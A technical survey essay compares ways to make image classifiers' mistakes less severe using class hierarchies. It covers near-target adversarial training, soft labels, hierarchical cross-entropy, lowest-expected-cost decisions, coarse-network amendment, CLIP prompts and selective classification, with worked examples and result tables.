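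Under untargeted ℓ2 attacks, the networks trained on hybrids made a considerably larger share of their mistakes within the assigned group, such as labeling a tulip as a wardrobe, and a smaller share among look-alikes, such as labeling a tulip as a rose. The network with the most hybrids and the stronger mix had the highest assigned-group share at every attack strength. On clean pictures, it was close to the ordinary network. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only as curves. A wrong class drawn at random would fall in the assigned group 17% of the time (4 of 24 classes) and among the look-alikes equally often.

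The two results overlap, because any mistake shifted into the assigned group must come from either the look-alikes or the other 16 classes. Still, the comparison is fairer than one between a real and a shuffled tree, since the ordinary network was tested with the same artificial groups.

It is less clear which part of the method worked. The hybrids gave the networks extra training pictures as well as new associations, and the split labels could have had their own effect. Training on hybrids that cross the assigned groups would test the effect of the extra pictures, and using split labels on unaltered photographs would test the effect of the labels. Bertinetto and colleagues got poor results with soft labels on a shuffled tree, which suggests that labels alone would not be enough, but their data and scoring were different.

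### What a small pixel change can teach

A generated hybrid of a butterfly and a couch can show parts of both, and the generator adds information about couches that the classifier lacks. A pixel attack follows the classifier's own gradients, so it can only exploit what the classifier already uses as evidence for "couch".

Small attacks often fail to make the network predict the target class, and they should fail especially often when the target looks nothing like the original. If an attack fails to turn a butterfly into a "couch", the image is still effectively an ordinary butterfly, but a split label trains the network to assign half the probability to "couch". This amounts to training with soft labels from a shuffled tree.

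If a small attack succeeds, it probably works through non-robust features, because the visible content has barely changed. A split label could then link butterflies to faint patterns that the network associates with couches. This link might help under mild degradation, but heavy blur or noise could wipe out the faint patterns too. Attacks with larger budgets can add visible parts, like the wheel on the ship in the 2022 paper, but a ship and a car already have more in common than a butterfly and a couch.

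Filus and Cruz-Duarte offer some evidence on how much harder it is to reach dissimilar target classes. On average across three undefended ImageNet classifiers, five attacks reached the class that WordNet rates most similar 55.6% of the time. They reached the least similar class 39% to 44% of the time, depending on which model or database was used to choose it. These averages include strong attacks that hit almost any target. The averages also don't separate the effect of looks from that of meaning, since the least similar classes usually differ in both.

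Near-target training on the 25 regrouped classes would separate the effects of similar meaning from those of similar looks, and it would need only the attack from the first study and the groups from the second. I expect small attacks to do worse than hybrids, but the result for large attacks with split labels is hard to guess.

### Who should choose the hierarchy

WordNet's designers wanted to record relations between words, and it has flaws even for that purpose. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) calls its hierarchy noisy and inconsistent, and rebuilds part of it in three levels, with 20 broad, 127 narrower and 505 specific classes. The broad classes are categories such as "dog", which people find natural and visually distinctive, so this hierarchy takes appearance into account.

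Other corrections are based only on meaning. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o and Wikipedia to check WordNet's links. One correction moves the indigo bunting from the finches to the cardinal family. This is biologically correct, but the bunting is a small bird with a stout, finch-like bill, so a more accurate taxonomy can be a worse guide to which birds look alike.

A language model can also build a hierarchy from scratch. *Just Leaf It* (2024) uses one to group the CIFAR-100 labels into a tree. For datasets without an existing taxonomy, Dong and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o propose superclasses, which took seconds, and then reviewed them by hand. However, a hierarchy that is quick to make may not suit near-target training. Filus and Cruz-Duarte had different models pick the most similar class as the attack's target. Attacks reached CLIP's choices 55.3% of the time,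 about as often as WordNet's, but reached those of two text-only models, BERT and TinyLlama, 47.7% and 45.9% of the time. If easier targets make better training attacks, CLIP would be the best of the three models to replace WordNet.

Another option is to ask people which pictures are similar. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher model to imitate people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. Its choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, close to the 66.7% ceiling set by disagreement among people. They then used the teacher to label many more sets of three ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned other vision models on those labels.

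Before this fine-tuning, one model represented lizards as close to certain plants and fruits with similar textures, colors or backgrounds. Afterward, lizards were closer to other animals. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Accuracy on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify improved by up to 9.5 points. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not measure mistake severity, but they made models group things by meaning even when things that looked alike differed in meaning. They used large pretrained models and no pixel attacks.

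Human judgments do not resolve this either. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) points out that similarity has no single definition, and that people's judgments of it depend on context and can be asymmetric. For example, cough syrup goes with prescription drugs in a medicine cabinet, but with apple juice in a bag where bottles might leak. A hierarchy can also contain prejudice. Abreu and colleagues warn against building biased relations into a model, and this risk applies whether the relations come from language models or from people.

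When the costs of mistakes are known, writing them down is more direct. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for deciding when a robot should act and when it should ask first, uses an explicit cost table and tests how much the results depend on it. When an unsafe action cost 5, the method's average cost in new settings was 0.050, against 0.059 for a simpler rule. When an unsafe action cost 100, the averages were 0.091 and 0.224. On another test set, halving the cost of asking gave a rival method the lower cost, at 0.112 against 0.159 for *CATWAY*. Studies of mistake severity could likewise report their rankings under several hierarchies or cost tables.

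Writing a full table is impractical for 100 classes, but the people who bear the consequences could mark the few confusions they most want to avoid and use a hierarchy for the rest. Near-target training can easily include these choices because it takes its targets from a list for each class. For example, if "prescription drugs" were deleted from the list for cough syrup, training with split labels would always lower the probability of that answer.

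## How does it compare with other ways of teaching a network which classes are close?

Several methods use a class hierarchy without attacking any images. They change the training labels, the loss, the network's features, or the rule that turns probabilities into an answer. Abreu and colleagues left a direct comparison with these methods to future work, and nobody appears to have published one by December 2026. Most of the papers include an ordinarily trained network, which allows an indirect comparison.

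### Soft labels

A soft label spreads probability over all the classes according to their distance from the true one. Bertinetto and colleagues give class *k* the following share when the true class is *y*:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{-\beta d(k,y)}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta d(j,y)}}$$

Here *d* is the height of the lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the whole tree. A large β puts nearly all the probability on the true class, and β = 0 spreads it equally across all classes. Training uses the normal cross-entropy loss.

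Take four classes from the small tree in the first section. For a picture of a bus, the common ancestors have heights 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the tree has height 3. With β = 4, the four exponentials are 1, 0.264, 0.069 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 1.351, gives the label:

| Class | Distance *d* | Soft label, β = 4 | Soft label, β = 10 | Split label, target "pickup truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
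| bus | 0 | 0.740 | 0.964 | 0.5 |
| pickup truck | 1/3 | 0.195 | 0.034 | 0.5 |
| streetcar | 2/3 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0.014 | under 0.001 | 0 |

The soft label is the same for every picture of a bus. It always gives the most weight to "bus" and ranks all the wrong classes. The split label gives "bus" and "pickup truck" equal weight and counts a streetcar and an oak as equally wrong. It would be a poor label for an unaltered photograph, and makes sense only because the attack has moved the picture toward a truck.

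With more classes, the small shares given to distant classes add up. In CIFAR-100's two-level hierarchy, β = 4 gives 0.30 of the label to the true class, a total of 0.16 to its four siblings, and a total of 0.53 to the 95 classes outside the superclass. More than half of the label then goes to classes that would be severe mistakes, although each of them gets very little.

### Hierarchical cross-entropy

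Bertinetto and colleagues' other method keeps the usual label and changes the loss. It breaks the probability of the true class into a chain of decisions down the tree. Let *c*<sub>0</sub> be the true class, *c*<sub>1</sub> its parent, and so on up to the root *c*<sub>h</sub>. Hierarchical cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{HXE}} = -\sum_{l=0}^{h-1} \lambda_l \log p(c_l \mid c_{l+1}), \qquad \lambda_l = e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{depth}(c_l)}$$

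If α = 0, all the weights are 1 and the sum is ordinary cross-entropy. As α grows, decisions far from the root get less weight, so confusing a bus with a truck adds little to the loss compared with confusing a vehicle with a tree.

Suppose a network assigns a picture of a bus probabilities of 0.6 for "bus", 0.2 for "pickup truck", 0.1 for "streetcar" and 0.1 for "oak". The probabilities in the chain are then 0.9 for "vehicles", 0.8/0.9 for "vehicles 1" given "vehicles", and 0.6/0.8 for "bus" given "vehicles 1". With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.17. Swapping the probabilities of "pickup truck" and "oak" raises the loss to 0.22 but leaves ordinary cross-entropy at 0.51.

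Garg and colleagues show that this loss is equivalent to a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropies, one for each level of the tree. The loss that Ma and colleagues added to adversarial training is the sum of a fine-class term and a superclass term, so in a two-level hierarchy it is hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.69, apart from a constant factor.

Both methods have a setting that controls how much the hierarchy matters. These are Bertinetto and colleagues' test results on a 608-class subset of ImageNet, whose tree has height 13:

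| Training | Error rate | Mistake severity | Distance over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |

The strong settings lower severity by 5% to 6%, but they raise the error rate by almost six points and worsen the distance over all images by more than a tenth. This pattern led Karthik and colleagues to object to averaging over mistakes only. The weak settings do little harm but bring little benefit on this dataset. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that the tension between accuracy and severity is related to the one between accuracy and robustness.

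### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

Conditional risk minimization leaves the trained network as it is and changes only the final decision. The idea is decades old, and Karthik and colleagues revived it for deep networks. Instead of the most probable class, it picks the class with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{k}{\arg\min} \sum_j C_{k,j}\, p_j$$

The cost *C*<sub>k,j</sub> of answering *k* when the truth is *j* is the height of their lowest common ancestor. Suppose a network is unsure about a blurred picture:

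| Answer | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| oak | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| bus | 0.25 | 1.70 |
| pickup truck | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| streetcar | 0.15 | 2.10 |

The cost of answering "bus" is 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 = 1.70. The usual rule gives "oak", but the new rule gives "bus", because there is a 0.60 probability that the picture shows some kind of vehicle. The new rule's answer is less likely to be exactly right, with a 25% chance instead of 40%.

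Karthik and colleagues prove that the answer never changes if the top class has a probability above 0.5. Let *i* be the top class, *j* any other class, and *h* the height of their common ancestor. Every class outside the group under that ancestor is equally far from *i* and *j*, so it adds the same amount to the expected distance for both answers. Classes within the group add at least *h* × *p*<sub>i</sub> to the expected distance for *j* and at most *h* × (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) for *i*. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is above 0.5, the expected distance is therefore smaller for *i*.

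The proof depends on penalties that come from a tree. With a hand-written penalty table, the best answer can differ from the most probable class even when the network is confident. Suppose a robot's network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "plate" and 0.1 to "phone", and the penalty is 20 for washing a phone and 1 for leaving a plate unwashed. The expected penalty is 2.0 for answering "plate" and 0.9 for answering "phone", so the robot should leave the object alone.

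With tree costs, the rule has little effect on the top answer because deep networks are usually confident. In Garg and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, it changed the error rate from 22.27% to 22.23% and the severity from 2.35 to 2.31. It improved the five highest-ranked classes much more, reducing their average distance from the true class from 2.24 to 1.11, which helps a system that considers several candidates.

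The rule also needs probabilities that match how often the network is right. On the ImageNet subset, Karthik and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.6 percentage points for ordinary training and 59 points for soft labels with β = 5. Rescaling the scores with a constant fitted on validation images reduced the soft-label gap to 11 points. When Garg and colleagues applied the rule to a network trained with β = 4, its error rate on that dataset rose from 39.0% to 82.7%, perhaps because its probabilities were too flat. A near-target network trained with split labels could have a similar problem, since those labels also train it to give the true class less than full probability. The ordinary phase of staged training may correct this.

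### Building the hierarchy into the features

Garg and colleagues wanted the network's internal features to reflect the hierarchy without losing accuracy. Their network has one output layer for each level of the tree, and all of these layers use the same features. The training loss has four parts:

1. Ordinary cross-entropy on the fine classes.
2. A consistency term, which pulls each broader layer's probabilities toward the sums of the probabilities one level below. The probability of "vehicles 1", for example, should match the total for its five members.
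3. A margin term, which pushes apart the predictions for images from different broad groups.
4. A geometric term, which turns the weights of each group toward the combined direction of its members' weights.

They compared this method with the others on CIFAR-100, using a small WideResNet and a tree of height 5. The figures are averages of three runs:

| Method | Error rate | Mistake severity | Distance over all images | Distance of top five |
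|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.3% | 2.35 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Ordinary, lowest expected cost | 22.2% | 2.31 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 27.0% | 2.38 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 32.2% | 2.21 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.1 | 28.4% | 2.43 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.6 | 30.4% | 2.29 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| Hierarchy-aware features | 22.3% | 2.24 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

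The advantage of hierarchy-aware features seems to come mostly from the geometric term. In a separate test that left out one term at a time, severity was 2.32 without the geometric term and 2.24 without the margin term. Hierarchy-aware features gave a similar gain on the species dataset iNaturalist, where severity fell from 2.39 to 2.28 at the same error rate of 36.4%. On the ImageNet subset, severity barely fell (7.05 to 7.03).

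The table probably makes the two methods from Bertinetto and colleagues look worse than they are. With β = 30 and a tree of height 5, a sibling class gets only 0.25% as much probability as the true class, so the label is almost an ordinary one. Yet the error rate is 4.7 points higher than with ordinary training. Garg and colleagues used plain gradient descent for ordinary training and for their own method, but they trained these two methods with Adam, a different procedure for updating the weights, because the two methods did best with it. In Bertinetto and colleagues' experiments, where all methods used Adam, β = 30 did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

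### Adding a network that knows only the broad groups

Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, trained two separate networks, one on the fine classes and one on their parent groups. They multiply each fine class's probability *q* by its parent's probability *r* and rescale:

$$s_k = \frac{q_k\, r_{\text{parent}(k)}}{\sum_j q_j\, r_{\text{parent}(j)}}$$

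If the second network gives the same blurred picture probabilities of 0.6 for "vehicles 1", 0.3 for "trees" and 0.1 for "vehicles 2", the products are 0.15 for the bus, 0.12 each for the oak and the pickup truck, and 0.015 for the streetcar. After rescaling, "bus" has a probability of 0.37, ahead of "oak" at 0.30. Unlike the lowest-cost rule with tree costs, this method can overturn an answer with a probability above 0.5.

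If the second network gives the true group the highest probability, the true class never loses probability. The denominator is a weighted average of the group probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest one.

| Dataset | Method | Error rate | Mistake severity | Distance over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Ordinary | 36.4% | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| iNaturalist | With coarse network | 35.3% | 2.15 | 0.76 |
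| ImageNet subset | Ordinary | 30.6% | 7.07 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet subset | With coarse network | 29.8% | 6.95 | 2.07 |

The network made fewer mistakes, and those it made were less severe on average, so additional mild mistakes cannot explain the drop in average severity. Eight other network designs also improved on iNaturalist. The improvement was largest when detailed labels were scarce. With species labels for ten images per species and group labels for all images, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.3% and average severity fell from 3.12 to 1.82.

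The drawback is having to train and run a second network. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding up the first network's fine-class probabilities to get the group probabilities, but severity then fell only to 2.36. The second network therefore adds information that the first one lacks. Some of the benefit may come simply from combining two networks, but the main tables don't include a pair of fine-class networks, which would test this.

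The formula resembles the divided design that Ma and colleagues used as a defense, but here the fine network was trained on every class. It is therefore less likely to confidently label a bus as an oak, at least when there is no attack.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments give mixed results on what a hierarchy adds. *When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) proposes a loss for a network that has an output for every group as well as every class. The loss moves part of the training label's probability from the class to the groups above it in the tree. With the dilution setting at 0.5, "bus" keeps half, "vehicles 1" gets a quarter, and the broader groups share the rest. A group's predicted probability includes everything below it, so "bus" and "vehicles 1" don't compete for probability.

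Networks trained with Chan and colleagues' loss were more accurate than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.5%. Each figure is the best of six runs for the new loss and the best of four for cross-entropy, which slightly favors the new loss. Chan and colleagues did not report mistake severity. On aircraft photographs, their ResNet-50 did at least as well as the one trained with cross-entropy on 59 of 70 aircraft families, but it was almost 11 points more accurate on specific aircraft models, so its remaining mistakes may not be milder.

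They also trained several methods under identical conditions on photographs of 555 kinds of bird. These are the accuracies for the ResNet-50:

| Loss or label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 59.1% |
| Label smoothing, same share for every class | 71.5% |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 70.4% |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Chan and colleagues' loss with label smoothing | 73.2% |

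Here soft labels and hierarchical cross-entropy improved accuracy, but label smoothing, which ignores the hierarchy, improved it slightly more. This is another reason to want a near-target control with evenly spread labels. Soft labels and hierarchical cross-entropy lowered accuracy, as they usually do, when Chan and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a large pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was then 96.6% with ordinary cross-entropy, 92.9% with soft labels and 92.7% with hierarchical cross-entropy.

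The clearest recent result on the severity of mistakes comes from *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025), which classifies images of microscopic algae. It compares a network that predicts every taxonomic level from class to species with one that predicts only the species. Each got 67 of 219 test images wrong, but the first network chose a species from the right genus in 62 of its mistakes, compared with 45 for the second. The mean distance of a mistake was 1.21 levels for the first network and 1.96 for the second. The test set is small, but the equal number of mistakes makes severity unusually easy to compare. The aircraft classifier in *H²EDL* showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

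For CLIP, the hierarchy can go into the text descriptions of the classes. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, asked a language model how each class looks different from its siblings and from the siblings of its ancestors. They also asked for descriptions that mention an ancestor, such as what a cleaver, "a type of knife", looks like. CLIP then compares each picture with the average of a class's descriptions. Nobody has to train or alter the model. These are averages over five datasets:

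| Method | Accuracy | Mistake severity | Distance over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with its original texts | 76.2% | 2.48 | 0.55 |
| Original texts, lowest expected cost | 76.2% | 2.44 | 0.54 |
| Generated descriptions without a hierarchy | 77.5% | 2.45 | 0.53 |
| Hierarchy-aware descriptions | 78.5% | 2.43 | 0.50 |

Most of the improvement is in accuracy, and more than half of that gain came from generated descriptions that did not use the hierarchy. When Liang and Davis used only the comparisons between siblings, the average mistake became even less severe on two datasets, but accuracy fell considerably because the model made many more mild mistakes.

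A hierarchy can also lower CLIP's accuracy. *MYOPIA* (2026) reports tests of a method that adjusts CLIP's scores for specific classes using its scores for broad groups. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 19.8% on traffic signs but fell from 89.0% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.6% to 10.8% on handwritten digits. The digits were grouped by their number of closed loops, which is hard to express in a short caption. A hierarchy for CLIP has to use groups that people describe in words.

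### Giving a broader answer

All of these methods still output a specific class. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) lets the classifier output a group of classes when no single class is probable enough. Its main rule starts at the most probable class and climbs the tree until the total probability under a node reaches a chosen threshold. If a network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.5 for "bus", 0.4 for "pickup truck" and 0.1 for "oak", a threshold of 0.8 produces the answer "vehicles 1".

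A vague answer should count for less than a specific one, so Goren and colleagues score each answer by how much it narrows down the possibilities:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{classes under the node})}{\log(\text{all classes})}$$

Coverage measures how specific an answer is. In CIFAR-100, a fine class scores 1, a superclass 0.65 and the root 0. For one large ImageNet network, 13% of answers were wrong when every answer had to be a specific class. When a threshold of 0.77 was used to allow broader answers, 4% were wrong and the average coverage was 0.8.

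For some tasks, this may be better than a mild mistake. A car can slow down for a "vehicle" without identifying the type, and "vehicle" is a safer answer than a wrong "pickup truck" if the next step depends on the details. But the rule starts from the most probable class, so it doesn't always help. For the blurred picture with "oak" at 0.40, it would move up from "oak" to "trees" and then to the root, although "vehicles" has a probability of 0.60.

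### Where a comparison with near-target training is possible

| Method | Clean images, against ordinary training | Blur, noise and similar defects | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | milder mistakes at strong settings, but usually more of them | no known test | no known test |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy | the same | no known test | similar loss, used in adversarial training, failed against attacks on every distant class |
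| Lowest expected cost | slightly milder, same accuracy | no known test | no known test |
| Hierarchy-aware features | milder, same accuracy | no known test | no known test |
| Added coarse network | milder, better accuracy | no known test | no known test |
| Hierarchy-aware prompts | slightly milder, better accuracy | no known test | no known test |
| Staged near-target training | more severe, accuracy unpublished | milder on 15 of 19 types at the highest strength | milder under heavy untargeted attacks |

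On clean CIFAR-100 images, every version of near-target training made more severe mistakes than ordinary training, whereas hierarchy-aware features made milder mistakes than ordinary training. The networks and hierarchies differed, so the size of the gap between the two methods is unknown. The alternatives also take less compute than staged training. The coarse network adds roughly one more ordinary training run, and the lowest-cost rule requires no training.

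The evidence isn't enough to rank the methods on blurred or noisy images, but results from Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the alternatives would still work on them. Across their 75 models, those that made milder mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures also tended to be more accurate on five altered or unusual versions of the dataset. Bringing a model's predictions into line with the hierarchy could also improve its accuracy on those versions. The lowest-cost rule might do more on such pictures than on clean ones, because it would change more answers when the network is less confident.

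Under a heavy attack, the same rule would probably help an ordinary network little, because attacks often make it confident in a wrong class. Adding a coarse network would force an attacker to fool two networks, but an attacker with access to both can attack them together, as Ma and colleagues did with their divided design. The methods that have improved results under attack, such as the curriculum of Jeanneret and colleagues and the hierarchical fine-tuning of CLIP, use the hierarchy within adversarial training, as near-target training does. None of these studies includes a near-target network.
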